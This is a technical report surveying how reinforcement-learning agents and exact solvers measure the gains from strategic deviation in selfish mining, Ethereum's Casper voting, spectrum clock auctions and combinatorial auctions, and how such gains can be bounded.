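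| Share of computing power | Optimal share of rewards | Gain over honesty | Part of the gain lost if revenue is 1% too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333 | 0.337 | 0.004 | 91% |
| 0.35 | 0.371 | 0.021 | 18% |
| 0.40 | 0.489 | 0.089 | 6% |
| 0.45 | 0.669 | 0.219 | 3% |

The agent could thus be very good at measuring the damage a large miner can do but poor at finding the smallest miner that can profit by deviating. Any threshold it finds is only an upper bound on the true one. Bitcoin is also a fairly easy test, because a simple hand-written strategy called L-stubborn mining comes within 0.01 of the optimal share, according to *Incentive Attacks in BTC* (2025).

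SquirRL can train where the exact solver's assumptions fail. Hou and colleagues trained an agent while its share of computing power fluctuated randomly around 40%, then simulated it with hourly data from four cryptocurrencies. With Bitcoin's data, it earned 58.5% of the rewards, compared with 56.6% for the strategy that is optimal for a constant share. The standard deviations were about 2 percentage points, and Hou and colleagues describe the differences as within statistical error.

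SquirRL was also tested on attacks between mining pools, groups of miners who share their rewards. Members show that they are working by submitting partial solutions to the puzzle. A pool can send some of its miners into a rival pool, where they submit partial solutions but discard any full one, so they collect a share of the rival's income without adding to it. Eyal had proved that two pools have a unique equilibrium in which each attacks the other. Two PPO agents, taking turns to adapt, came within 0.01 of the equilibrium strategies and rewards after a million rounds. One of the pools had only 0.1 of the total computing power, so an error of 0.01 in its strategy could be a tenth of the power it had to allocate. Each round was a single decision, so the experiment did not test planning ahead.

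### When several miners are strategic

The optimal strategy for a lone selfish miner assumes that everyone else is honest. To test whether it is also an equilibrium, Hou and colleagues simulated an honest miner, a miner using that strategy and a third miner trained by SquirRL. The trained miner earned more than it would have by also using the lone miner's strategy, so the strategy is not an equilibrium in the simulated game.

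Oddly, the trained miner sometimes earned less than the honest one in the first version of this experiment. Earlier models let strategic miners see the honest miner's move before choosing their own, which is a cautious assumption with one attacker but can harm one of them when there are two. Suppose A votes 0 or 1 at random, B tries to vote against A, and C earns one point for each vote on the winning side. C always earns 2 if B can see A's vote, but sometimes earns 3 if B can't, because all three may agree. In the mining simulator, moving second also meant that a strategic miner could not fully imitate an honest one. Hou and colleagues corrected this by making the honest miner an ordinary player with a fixed strategy and putting four turns between blocks, which left time to react.

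When three strategic miners learned at once, none earned more than it would have by mining honestly, even though the training included a temporary bonus for withholding blocks. In one run, a miner began to match more often, lost income and soon returned to honest mining. Hou and colleagues conclude that honest mining may be an equilibrium among three or more strategic miners, and note that this would fit the fact that no selfish mining had been observed at the time. They do not claim a proof, and failing to find a profitable deviation is weak evidence that none exists. The survey by Li and colleagues also cites contrary evidence from simulations in which miners could hold at most two secret blocks. There, the threshold for profitable deviation fell as the number of attackers rose.

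### Honest voting combined with selfish mining

SquirRL's most original result concerns Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget, a voting system that Ethereum's developers planned to add to mining. Participants called validators put down deposits and vote on *checkpoints*, blocks at regular intervals along the chain. When checkpoints compete, validators should vote for the one on the longest chain. A checkpoint is *justified* once it has more than two-thirds of the votes, weighted by deposit. When the next checkpoint on the same chain is justified, the earlier one becomes permanent. Validators who back the winning checkpoint earn interest, and those who back a rival lose part of their deposits.

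Earlier work showed that honest voting is an equilibrium for validators with less than a third of the voting power, but that result covers only the voting. Which vote counts as honest depends on the longest chain, and a selfish miner can change which chain that is during the vote.

The trained agent, which both mined and voted, learned to do this. It built a secret branch containing two checkpoints and published the first when an honest checkpoint appeared, so that the two competed for votes. It waited until the honest checkpoint had almost a third of the votes, then published the rest of its branch. The remaining validators followed the rule and voted for the checkpoint on the agent's branch, which was now the longer chain. The validators who had voted early were penalized, even though they had also voted honestly.

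Hou and colleagues report that the agent's share of the voting rewards was up to 30% higher than under honest behaviour. This figure excludes mining rewards, which were about ten times as large as voting rewards in their simulation, so a 30% rise in voting income alone would add less than 3% to a participant's total income.

Even that may overstate what the agent gained from voting, because a share can rise when others are penalised. In the simulated rules, if a fraction m of the votes go to the winning checkpoint, a correct vote earns mρ/2 per unit of deposit and a wrong one earns about mρ/2 − ρ, where ρ is now a small interest rate. Suppose the attacker holds 30% of the deposits, honest validators with 33% vote early for the losing checkpoint, and the remaining 37% vote with the attacker for the winner. Then m is 0.67, and the attacker earns 0.3 × 0.335ρ, or about 0.10ρ. This is a third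 less than the 0.15ρ it would have earned if everyone had voted for the same checkpoint. Its share still rises, because the honest validators together lose about 0.10ρ instead of earning 0.35ρ.

For block rewards, a larger share eventually means a larger income, because the difficulty adjusts. Vote rewards have no such adjustment, so a larger share need not mean a larger income. Honest voting stops being an equilibrium if participants maximise their share of the rewards, as the agent did. If they maximise income, the attack has to earn enough extra block rewards to cover its cost. Hou and colleagues also warn that honest validators who earn too little may leave, which could raise the attacker's share of the votes above a third.

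The simulation also simplified Casper by putting checkpoints 10 blocks apart instead of 50, fixing the total deposit and the interest rate, and having honest votes arrive in random batches of about 10% each. The attacker always held the same share of computing power and deposits. Ethereum gave up mining in 2022, so it never used this combination of mining and Casper.

### Later agents and exact solvers

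The survey by Li and colleagues collects the smallest share at which deviating pays in later models:

| Model | Method | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum with mining | Hand-designed strategy | 26% |
| Ethereum with mining | Exact solver | 24.7% |
| Bitcoin with occasional very high fees, after 3, 4 and 5 further halvings of the block reward | Reinforcement learning with tree search | 20%, 17%, 12% |
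| Bitcoin with 50% or 75% of other miners open to bribes | Reinforcement learning with tree search | 21%, 19% |
| Chains that choose block producers by coins held | Deep Q-learning | 24.2% |

Ethereum is the clearest case of an exact solver beating a learning agent. Hou and colleagues had considered its state space too large to solve exactly, and SquirRL did earn up to 1% more there than the strategy that is optimal for Bitcoin. The following year, Bar-Zur, Eyal and Tamar solved a similar model with a new method. After each step, their simulated process continues with probability

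(1 − 1/H)^D

where D is the number of blocks that the step adds to the difficulty count. A run then lasts for about H such blocks on average, whatever the miner does. The miner's total reward per run is therefore nearly proportional to its share, and a standard solver can maximise it. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/H. A more compact description of the uncles and a matrix that stores only possible transitions made the calculation fit in memory.

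The exact strategy earned more than SquirRL's at every level of computing power compared. Part of the difference may come from the models, since the one used for the exact strategy gave the miner more freedom over when to reveal a block, and the comparison included only one trained policy. But a learning agent would probably struggle near the threshold in any case, because a miner with 24.68% of the computing power gains only 0.000006 by deviating, far less than SquirRL's usual error.

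Learning agents are more useful when rewards vary. Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg point out that most studies of selfish mining count only the fixed block reward, although some blocks bring in much more. *WeRLman* (Bar-Zur, Abu-Hanna and colleagues) added occasional "whale" transactions with very high fees, which made the state space too large for exact methods. Its agent produced the falling thresholds for Bitcoin in the table. (The survey's text gives the 17% figure as Ethereum's, but its table lists it under Bitcoin.) In *Deep Bribe* (Bar-Zur, Dori and colleagues, 2023), the agent could also bribe other miners to support its branch in a tie by leaving high-fee transactions for them to collect.

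Sarenche, Nikova and colleagues (2024), in *Bitcoin under Volatile Block Rewards*, found a flaw in WeRLman's simulator. The simulator drew the next transaction before the agent chose its action, so the agent's choice could depend on whether a whale was coming, which real miners cannot foresee. The agent could withhold an ordinary block only when a whale would follow, and later use that block to void a rival's block and recover the fee. Without this foresight, the threshold was higher, though still below the one for fixed rewards.

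Sarenche and colleagues then modelled fees that build up while miners search for a block. A selfish miner who voids a rival's block returns its transactions to the pool and can then collect their fees, so deviating can be profitable before the difficulty adjusts. If half the honest miners receive the attacker's block first in a tie, the threshold for immediate profit falls to 16% as the fixed reward approaches zero. This figure is an upper bound, calculated with an exact solver on a simplified model. For more realistic fees, they trained an actor-critic agent, which learns a policy together with an estimate of each state's value.

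Exact solvers also have limits. *Automated Selfish Mining Analysis for DAG-Based PoW Consensus Protocols* (Keller, 2025) presents a program that turns a short description of a protocol into a decision process and solves it. With a cap of 100,000 states, the program can handle only 6 to 11 blocks at a time, while one protocol's proposed settings require 51 parallel votes before the chain grows by a block. Keller also found that the best strategies against Ethereum involve more than one fork at once. SquirRL's agent and Bar-Zur, Eyal and Tamar's solver could each keep only one secret branch, so even the exact threshold of 24.68% may be too high for a miner who can keep several. For larger problems, Keller suggests using reinforcement learning and checking what the agent learns against exact solutions of small cases.

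## Spectrum clock auctions played by trained bidders

Governments allocate most mobile spectrum by auction, and many now use a *clock auction*. The auctioneer groups interchangeable licences into products and announces a price for each. Each round, bidders state how many licences of each product they want at the current prices. If total demand for a product exceeds supply, its price rises by a set percentage and another round begins. The auction ends when no product has excess demand. Canada's 2023 auction of the 3800 MHz band took 98 rounds and raised about 2.16 billion Canadian dollars (Jalili Shani, Joseph and colleagues, *Beyond Revenue and Welfare*, 2025).

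Two further rules complicate the bidding. An *activity rule* stops bidders from hiding their interest until late in the auction. Each licence carries a number of eligibility points, and the total points in a bidder's request cannot rise from one round to the next. In many of these auctions, the auctioneer also rejects any reduction in a bid that would take demand for a product from above its supply to below it, because some licences would then go unsold. A bidder who asks to swap one product for another may therefore get only part of the swap.

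### Why straightforward bidding is not a best response

Bidders in a clock auction never report their values, so the closest equivalent to truthful reporting is straightforward bidding, which ignores later rounds. The format is not exactly truthful, so a learning agent that finds a profitable deviation does not contradict any proof. The open questions are how much bidders gain by deviating and how deviating affects the auction's outcome.

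Suppose two identical licences are for sale. Bidder A values a first licence at 10 and a second at 8, and bidder B values them at 10 and 6. The price starts at 1 and rises by 1 each round. If both bid straightforwardly, B stops bidding for a second licence at a price of 6, and A does the same at 8. Each wins one licence for 8, and A earns 2. If A asks for only one licence from the start, the auction ends at a price of 6 and A earns 4.

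This strategy is called demand reduction. *Bidding efficiently in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions with incomplete information* (2024), which studies a related format, adds that bidders have to manage limited budgets and avoid losing eligibility. Straightforward bidding is optimal in some special cases, such as auctions of a single item and auctions where every bidder wants just one item and doesn't mind which (Zeroual, Akian and colleagues, *Optimal Strategy against Straightforward Bidding in Clock Auctions*, 2025).

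### A choice between two kinds of licence

d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024), in *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained bidders to predict the effect of a small rule change. When several bidders ask to drop licences of the same product at once, the auctioneer may be able to grant only some of the requests. In Canada's 3500 MHz auction, the auctioneer put the bidders in random order and processed each bidder's whole request in turn. d'Eon and colleagues compared this *drop-by-bidder* rule with a *drop-by-licence* rule, which puts each licence into the random queue separately.

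The main experiments had two bidders and two products. One product was a single unencumbered licence, priced at $12 million. The other was four encumbered licences, each with 60% of the bandwidth and an opening price of $7 million. Prices rose by 5% a round. The simulation began midway through an auction, after each bidder had asked for three encumbered licences for two rounds and driven their price to $7.72 million. At that price, as much bandwidth as the unencumbered licence provides would cost about $12.9 million, so a bidder might want to drop two encumbered licences and bid for the unencumbered one instead.

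If both bidders try this in the same round, the auctioneer can grant only two of the four requested drops, because demand for encumbered licences is six and supply is four. Under drop-by-bidder, one bidder gets both drops and completes the switch, while the other keeps three encumbered licences. Under drop-by-licence, there is a two-in-three chance that each bidder drops one licence, and then neither has enough points to pick up the unencumbered licence. If an encumbered licence carries 3 points and the unencumbered one 5, each bidder started with 9 points but would need 11 to hold two encumbered licences and the unencumbered one.

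Such a failed switch can sharply reduce the value of a bidder's spectrum. It leaves the bidder with 35% of the bandwidth on sale, compared with 53% before the switch and 47% if the switch had succeeded. d'Eon and colleagues drew the bidders' values from a model based on Canada's 2014 auction. In that model, an operator needs a critical amount of spectrum to provide good service. It reaches half its maximum value at a share drawn between 35% and 50%, and its value changes steeply around that point.

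Each bidder had one, two, three, five or seven equally likely types and did not know its rival's type. The researchers discarded sampled games in which a bidder was too weak to matter or the auction might have run too long. The results therefore describe fairly close auctions that were small enough to solve.

### How the bidders learned

The first learner was Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimisation (MCCFR), from a family of methods best known for solving poker. It keeps a table with an entry for every *information state*, meaning everything a bidder knows when it has to act. For each action a in that state, the table records a running total R(a) of how much more the bidder would have earned with that action than with its current strategy. The next strategy is

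probability of a = max(R(a), 0) / Σ max(R(a′), 0)

where the sum is over all available actions a′. Suppose a bidder chooses equally among three bids that would earn 4, 6 and 0. Its average is 3.33, so the totals after one round of learning are 0.67, 2.67 and −3.33, and the new probabilities are 20%, 80% and 0. These totals are the "regret" in the method's name. "Monte Carlo" means that the program tries every action of one bidder but samples the rival's actions and the types. The final strategy is an average over the whole run.

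The second learner was PPO, the policy gradient method that Hou and colleagues used for several miners at once. It replaces the table with a neural network, which can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. But it learns only from the bids it makes, whereas MCCFR compares all the bids available in each state it visits. PPO was also sensitive to its settings. Many of the 60 random configurations that d'Eon and colleagues tried did badly, but the best one always brought NashConv, the bidders' combined gain from best responses, below 0.1.

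Three modelling choices shaped what the bidders learned:

- **Penalties to break ties.** A bidder who is certain to lose can drop out at once or drive up the rival's price, and earns nothing either way. During training, each bid therefore incurred a penalty between 0, for the most profitable bundle at current prices, and 1, for the least. The researchers removed the penalties before calculating NashConv.
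- **Opponents that err.** Agents that train together can come to depend on perfect coordination. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, some near-perfect teams failed to score a single point when paired with agents from other training runs. MCCFR's simulated opponents therefore chose a random action 1% of the time.
- **Rounding to pure strategies.** After training, each bidder always took its most probable action. This made NashConv much easier to compute, because the program no longer had to follow every action that a rival might randomly choose.

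The penalties helped MCCFR reach exact equilibria more often. The errors slowed early learning and made no difference to NashConv later on.

### What two trained bidders did

d'Eon and colleagues did 1,000 runs, covering every combination of 25 sets of values, two drop rules, two learners and ten random seeds. They discarded 24 runs in which NashConv was above 0.1. NashConv was exactly 0 in 904 of the remaining runs. The program calculated each best response by exhaustive search, so no deviation was profitable in those 904 runs.

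Straightforward bidding did much worse. In the games with seven types, its NashConv ranged from 0.18 to 3.10. With two bidders, at least one could therefore gain at least half of that, or 0.09 to 1.55 depending on the game. If the unit is a million dollars, as it is for the prices, the largest gains were substantial for bidders considering bundles that cost about $23 million. The NashConv values are exact for the simulated games, not lower bounds from search. Part of the gain may come from the straightforward bidders ignoring the risk that the auctioneer would grant only part of a switch.

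The trained bidders allowed for that risk. Under drop-by-licence, they avoided switching at the same time, and no equilibrium involved a lottery between competing requests. With three or more types, this could prolong the auction and raise revenue, though it reduced welfare. Under drop-by-bidder, they were more willing to switch together, and the auction then ended immediately.

A designer who assumed straightforward bidding would have reached the opposite conclusion about revenue. Straightforward bidders kept switching together under drop-by-licence and often left a licence unsold, so drop-by-bidder seemed to earn more. In auctions where each bidder had only one possible type, bidders knew their rival's values. Trained bidders could then usually avoid lotteries under both rules, and the difference between the rules disappeared.

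### Adding a third bidder

The larger games had three bidders with three types each, a fifth encumbered licence and price increases of 20%. They contained 8,000 to 40,000 information states, compared with at most about 700 in the smaller games. Each learner trained for eight hours, and the program then had an hour to compute NashConv.

| Learner | Runs | NashConv computed within an hour | Result where computed |
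|---|---|---|---|
| MCCFR | 100 | 46 | 0 in 36 runs, at most 0.03 in the rest |
| PPO | 50 | 37 | Above 3 in almost all, above 10 in most |

MCCFR did well wherever its results could be checked, but the 54 unchecked runs may differ from the rest. Outside two-player zero-sum games, this kind of learning is not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, so success in one run is limited evidence about another. The economic conclusion also changed, with drop-by-bidder now leading to longer auctions, higher revenue and higher welfare across all 100 MCCFR runs. A regulator therefore could not safely apply the two-bidder finding to a real auction with a dozen bidders.

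PPO's failure is a reason for caution when testing an auction with off-the-shelf deep reinforcement learning. The same configuration had worked reliably in the smaller games, but in the larger ones its bidders missed large gains, and this could not have been seen from their results without the exact calculation. When exact calculation is impossible, a tester has to rely on a lower bound from search or on a separate proof that limits what the search missed. However, all the bidders here were learning at once, so the experiment doesn't show that PPO would fail at the simpler task of finding a deviation against fixed straightforward bidders.

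d'Eon and colleagues suspected that PPO needed new settings for the larger games, and later evidence makes this plausible. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, ran 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information, such as noughts and crosses in which players cannot see each other's moves. They calculated exactly how much a best response could exploit each learned strategy. Well-tuned policy gradient methods, including PPO, did at least as well as more specialised deep learning methods, including one based on counterfactual regret minimisation.

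Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have given PPO too little reward for keeping its choices random, since games with hidden information seem to need more of this reward than single-agent problems do. d'Eon and colleagues tried only weights between 0 and 0.0001 for it, which may have been too low. But Rudolph and colleagues compared deep learning methods with each other on five two-player, zero-sum games, so their results don't show that PPO can match tabular MCCFR in an auction.

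### Checking learned bidders against a known solution

In *Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions*, Nelson, Stanick and colleagues (2026) tested MCCFR on a simpler clock auction that they had solved by hand. Bidders compete for one item and pay a fee for each round they stay in, which the seller may refund. In 141 of 150 cases, the learned probabilities of staying in were within five percentage points of the predicted ones.

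Their auction also shows when rounding to pure strategies would be a mistake. Suppose two bidders know that the item is worth 2, staying in costs 0.1 a round, and the seller refunds the fee only for the last of four decisions. In equilibrium, each bidder stays in with probability 0.8 at the third decision. If both probabilities were rounded to 1, competition would push the price up to 2 and each bidder would lose the 0.1 fee, which either could avoid by dropping out. Nelson and colleagues therefore kept the learned probabilities.

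A bidder can make a large mistake in a rare situation and still have little to gain from deviating on average. With four bidders, Nelson and colleagues counted a result as an equilibrium if no bidder could gain more than 0.002 on average. All four receive good news about the item's value in only 0.8% of auctions. A bidder who lost 0.2 in each of those auctions would lose 0.0016 on average, so the result would still count as an equilibrium. NashConv has the same weakness, because it also averages over types.

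### The best strategy against straightforward bidders

In December 2025, Zeroual and colleagues calculated the best response to straightforward bidders in a model of France's 2020 5G spectrum auction, which sold 11 identical blocks. They used dynamic programming rather than a learning agent, so their results could serve as a benchmark for trained bidders.

For identical items, any number of straightforward bidders behave together like one larger straightforward bidder. If a strategic bidder knows that combined bidder's values, the solution is short. Let p(k) be the lowest price at which the rivals leave k licences free, and v(k) the value of k licences to the strategic bidder. The best strategy is to ask in every round for the k that maximises

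v(k) − k × p(k)

In the earlier example with two licences, p(1) is 6 and p(2) is 10. The bidder earns 10 − 6 = 4 from one licence and 18 − 20 = −2 from two, so it should ask for one throughout.

A real bidder doesn't know its rivals' values, but it may know roughly how they are distributed and can watch total demand fall as the price rises. Zeroual and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about that distribution, the bidder needs to remember only the latest total demand. A bidder using the resulting strategy never asks for more than a straightforward bidder would. They simulated 10,000 auctions for each of several sets of values. When values were uniformly distributed, the strategic bidder earned 94% to 95% of what a perfectly informed bidder could earn, compared with about 88% for a straightforward bidder. Deviating therefore raised the bidder's profit by about 7%, which a learning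 agent with an error of a few per cent could easily miss.

*Dynamics of multidimensional Simple Clock Auctions* (Zeroual, Akian and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to several products and a bidder with perfect information. If the rivals treat the products as substitutes, so that a higher price for one never reduces their demand for another, the bidder's best strategy is again to repeat a single request.

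If the products are worth more together, a bidder may gain by first asking for one it does not want. Suppose a rival values A at 1, B at 2 and the pair at 5, with one of each on sale. Prices are 2.9 for A and 1.8 for B, so the rival wants both. Another bidder wants only A. If it asks for A immediately, the price of A rises to 3.1, the rival settles for B, and the bidder pays 3.1. If it asks for B first, the price of B rises to 2.2 and the pair costs 5.1, so the rival drops out. The bidder can then switch to A and pay 2.9. An agent that could ask only for products it values would never find this strategy.

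### Several equilibria, and threats nobody would carry out

A best response to straightforward bidding may not be a good strategy if rivals also deviate. Zeroual and colleagues show this in a simplified version of a 2017 Australian auction, using random values consistent with its outcome. Two operators, TPG and Vodafone, bid for two licences in each of two bands. If each assumes that the other bids straightforwardly, Vodafone asks for two licences in the first band and TPG asks for one in the second. The auction ends immediately, with one licence in the second band unsold. TPG would have done better by asking for both licences in that band, so the two strategies are not an equilibrium.

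An auction may also have several equilibria with different revenues. d'Eon and colleagues repeated each run with different random seeds to look for them, and some appeared under only one of the two learning algorithms. They advise designers to consider the whole range of outcomes and not to assume that the most frequent one is the most likely, because its frequency partly reflects the learning algorithm. The penalties that favoured straightforward bids may also have influenced which equilibria appeared. Having several equilibria matters less in two-player zero-sum games, because a player can safely play its part of any of them.

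Some equilibria rest on *non-credible threats*, which a bidder would not want to carry out if challenged. Suppose two licences start at a price of 1. A strong bidder values each at 10, and a weak one wants a single licence, worth 3 to it. If the strong bidder asks for both, the weak bidder's strategy is to stay in until the price reaches 9. The strong bidder would earn 9 by asking for one licence and 2 by holding out for both, so it asks for one. The weak bidder earns 2 and never carries out the threat. NashConv is 0, because neither bidder can gain by changing its own strategy.

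But if the strong bidder fought, a sensible weak bidder would drop out at a price of 3, and the strong bidder would earn 14. d'Eon and colleagues saw threats like this when they tried to limit the auction's length by penalising every bidder if it ran too long. Weak bidders threatened to keep bidding up to the limit, which forced stronger ones to give up a licence. They removed the limit, but could not rule out other non-credible threats. Stricter definitions of equilibrium exclude such threats by requiring sensible behaviour even in situations that never arise in equilibrium.

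### Do real bidders bid straightforwardly?

Jalili Shani and colleagues argue that learning methods still cannot handle auctions of realistic size, and that assuming straightforward bidding can predict outcomes well enough. They estimated the bidders' values from the 3800 MHz auction, then simulated it with straightforward bidders. Four of the five main companies won the same licences as in the real auction, and simulated revenue was 6% below actual revenue. For the earlier 3500 MHz auction, it was 10% below.

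This is weak evidence that the companies bid straightforwardly. The estimates came from the same bids that the simulation was meant to reproduce, and the researchers had first smoothed out reversals in demand, which they considered typical of strategic behaviour. Demand reduction can also look exactly like straightforward bidding. In the earlier example, the bidder who asks for one licence throughout bids just as a straightforward bidder would if a second licence were worth nothing to it. A model fitted to those bids would reproduce the outcome but underestimate the bidder's values, and could then mispredict the outcome under different rules.

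Researchers also still assume straightforward bidding when they train the auctioneer. In *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero (2026) trained a network to find market-clearing prices in few rounds. Their simulated bidders always answer straightforwardly, so the experiments do not show how the network would perform against bidders who misstate their demand to lower later prices.

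## Learned best responses in multi-stage auctions, and proofs that bound what was missed

The PPO bidders that did badly in the larger clock auctions were all learning at once. In 2023, Thoma and colleagues tried deep reinforcement learning on an easier problem, in which one bidder learned while its rivals kept to fixed strategies. They chose auctions with known best responses, so they could measure how much profit the agent missed. Other researchers have proved upper bounds on how much a search can miss when the best response is unknown.

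### One learning bidder against fixed rivals

In each round, the agent observes its own value and the history of winners and prices, then chooses a bid. Its reward is the value of what it wins minus what it pays. It can't see its rivals' values, so the network has to learn to use the information about them in past prices.

The best bid depends on the agent's value, so the agent has to learn a strategy for each value it might have. Thoma and colleagues speed this up by relabelling past episodes with other values. Once a bidder has chosen its bid, its value affects its reward but not who wins or at what price. Suppose an agent with value 0.3 bids 0.5 and wins at a price of 0.4, for a loss of 0.1. With a value of 0.9, the same bid would have earned 0.5, so the program can reuse the episode to train the agent for that value.

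Relabelling requires an algorithm that can learn from bids its current policy would not make. The researchers used soft actor-critic, a form of the actor-critic method that maximises the expected total of

reward + α × entropy

where entropy measures how random the agent's bids are, and α sets how much that counts. The second term keeps the agent experimenting.

The tests covered single sales, sales of two items one after the other, and a *split-award* auction, in which a buyer wants two units and may buy them from one supplier or two.

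| Auction | Rivals' strategy | Best possible profit | Agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, 1 item, 2 bidders | Honest | 0.1667 | 0.1654 |
| First-price, 1 item, 2 bidders | Bid half their value | 0.1667 | 0.1657 |
| First-price, 2 items in turn, 3 bidders | Honest | 0.1458 | 0.1442 |
| Split-award, 2 suppliers | Honest | 0.9 | 0.8813 |
| Split-award, 3 suppliers | Equilibrium | 0.05 | 0.0498 |

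In the third auction, each bidder wants one item and leaves after winning. The best response is to lose the first round on purpose. The winner pays its full value, so the agent learns that the remaining rival's value is lower. An agent with a value of 0.8 should bid 0.4 in the second round if the first item sold for 0.6, and 0.3 if it sold for 0.3, since that bid is certain to win. Honest bids would earn nothing, so the best response's entire expected payoff of 0.1458 is a gain from deviating. The agent found 99% of it.

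The agent also learned to lose the first round of the split-award auction. Each supplier has a cost parameter between 1 and 2. Its first unit costs 0.2 times that parameter to produce, and its second costs 0.8 times the parameter. Suppose the rival has a parameter of 1.5 and wins the first round at an honest price of 0.30, which reveals the parameter. A second unit would cost the rival 1.20, so the agent can charge almost 1.20 for its own first unit, which costs it at most 0.40. The agent found 98% of the available gain.

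Against rivals who play an equilibrium, no deviation is profitable, and the agent can at best match the equilibrium profit. In the second-price auction it earned 0.0013 less than an honest bidder would have. An agent this accurate could easily miss a real gap of 0.001. (In a sixth test, with two items and equilibrium rivals, the paper lists a profit of 0.262 against an optimum of 0.25, but a difference of only 0.002, so one of these figures may be a misprint.)

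The agent's profits were closer to optimal than its bids were, because profit changes little near the best bid. In the first-price example from the start of this report, a bid that is off by 0.05 lowers profit by only 0.0025. The method is therefore better at estimating the gap than at showing exactly how a bidder would exploit it. The tests had at most three bidders and two rounds, far fewer rounds than a real spectrum auction.

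### Learned deviations as part of a design

A designer can also train deviating agents alongside a mechanism and penalise the mechanism for whatever they gain. *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) does this for mechanisms that give advice and use no payments. Participants report their types, and the mechanism recommends a policy to each, much as a navigation app takes drivers' destinations and suggests routes. A participant can lie, ignore the advice, or refuse to take part.

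A player may gain most by both lying and disobeying, because a lie changes the mechanism's advice to everyone else. In one test game, a version of Chicken, each player is risk-averse or risk-taking and chooses to yield or dare. Suppose both players are risk-averse, and the mechanism advises the first to yield and the second to dare, which earns them 1 and 3. If the first player claims to be risk-taking, the advice that maximises the total payoff under the reported types is for the first to dare and the second to yield. The first player then earns 3 instead of 1.

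Guresti and colleagues define the gap as the average, over everyone's types, of

max over θ′ and π′ of U(π′, advice to others after report θ′) − U(honest and obedient)

where θ′ is a false report and π′ the policy the deviator then follows. As with the average ex-post regret of a neural auction, the deviator can choose its lie and its policy to suit everyone's types.

Calculating the maximum exactly would take a full run of reinforcement learning after every small change to the mechanism. The researchers instead train a network Q that estimates what a deviator would earn after a given lie and action, and a network V that estimates what an honest participant would earn. The mechanism's penalty is the sum, over all lies and actions, of

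max(0, Q − V)

If lying and then daring is worth 6 and honesty is worth 5, the penalty is 1. But if Q underestimates the deviation's value as 4.8, the penalty is 0 and does not push training to remove the opportunity. Training against weak deviators therefore produces a mechanism that only looks truthful, as happened with some neural auctions. If Q is too high, training lowers welfare to prevent deviations that would have been unprofitable.

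The experiments covered two repeated matrix games, a lane-changing game with 15 or 30 drivers, and two route-choice games with 10. The penalised versions generally left less to gain from deviating than the same learning methods trained only to maximise welfare. In Chicken, the gain from misreporting was several times larger without the penalty. With the penalty, welfare was usually somewhat lower in the matrix games but often higher in the traffic games, perhaps because the deviators' experience helped the mechanism explore.

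Guresti and colleagues calculated the remaining gaps exactly only in the matrix games, by trying every policy. In the traffic games they estimated them with the trained value networks. These estimates aren't bounds, because a network's prediction can be too high or too low. To get a valid lower bound, one could fix the finished mechanism, train a new deviator against it and record what that deviator earns.

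When someone refuses to take part, the mechanism advises the others to follow learned policies that punish that person, but carrying out the punishment may hurt the others too. Such punishments resemble the non-credible threats in the clock auctions. Guresti and colleagues accept this limitation, arguing that participants would find it hard to modify policies supplied as code.

### Bounding the loss between grid points

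In a *combinatorial auction*, participants bid on bundles of goods. *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification* (Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues, 2018) separates the search for good strategies from the proof that they are good. The search starts from honest bidding and repeatedly moves each bidder's strategy part of the way towards a best response to the others. The proof then puts an upper bound on what a bidder could gain from any further deviation. The same proof method can test honest bidding directly.

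Separating the search from the proof guards against what Bosshard and colleagues call the false precision problem. A program that allows only bids of zero will report that bidding zero is an exact equilibrium, because it has excluded every profitable deviation in advance. The search can therefore simplify strategies for speed, but the proof has to cover every possible bid.

It also has to cover every possible value, which no program can check one by one. For a bidder interested in a single bundle, the argument has four steps:

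1. Divide the possible values into intervals, and let the bidder make the same bid for every value in an interval.
2. With the bid fixed, expected profit is the probability of winning times the value, minus the expected payment. Plotted against the value, this is a straight line.
3. The best possible profit at each value is the highest of all such lines, one for each bid. The highest of many straight lines forms a curve that bends upwards, so between two points it never rises above the straight line that joins them.
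4. The loss from not playing a best response is therefore at most the difference between two straight lines. That difference is largest at one end of the interval, so checking the two ends covers every value between them.

In the earlier first-price example, a bidder with value v who bids b earns b(v − b), and the best bid, v/2, earns v²/4. Suppose the bidder bids 0.3 for every value from 0.6 up to 0.8.

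| Value | Best possible profit | Profit from bidding 0.3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

A bidder whose value is in the interval can lose at most 0.01. At a value of 0.7, for example, the loss is 0.0025. Halving the width of the intervals, while still bidding half the lower end, would reduce the limit to 0.0025.

The proof makes no assumption about how the auction allocates goods or sets payments, but it requires that values are bounded, that profit is value minus payment, and that bidders' values are independent. If a high value made high rival bids more likely, the probability of winning with a fixed bid would change with the bidder's value, and the line in step 2 would no longer be straight. For correlated values, Bosshard and colleagues check a dense grid and report the largest loss they find, which is only a lower bound on the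 true maximum.

Their largest auction had eight goods and six bidders, each interested in two bundles. For bundle values of up to 1 or 2, depending on the bidder, they limited the gain from deviating to 0.0019 under both first-price and VCG-nearest payments. VCG-nearest, a common rule in practice, sets payments as close to VCG's as possible while ensuring that no group of bidders would jointly offer the seller more. The computation took 198 core-hours for first-price payments and 3,921 for VCG-nearest, where verification used about three-quarters of the time.

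The VCG-nearest equilibrium included an unexpected form of overbidding. Suppose a large bidder values ABCD highly and EFGH only moderately, and wins ABCD while two small bidders win EF and GH. Overbidding on EFGH raises the small bidders' VCG payments, which can lower what the large bidder pays. The large bidder risks winning EFGH at a loss, but the risk is small when it values ABCD much more.

The proof requires the best possible profit at each end of every interval, but Bosshard and colleagues only estimate it, using a local search and random samples of the rivals' bids. Pieroth and Sandholm (2024) point out in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* that the theory does not account for the error from either the search or the sampling. If the search in the example had found a profit of only 0.155 at a value of 0.8, the limit for that interval would have been 0.005, half the correct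 figure.

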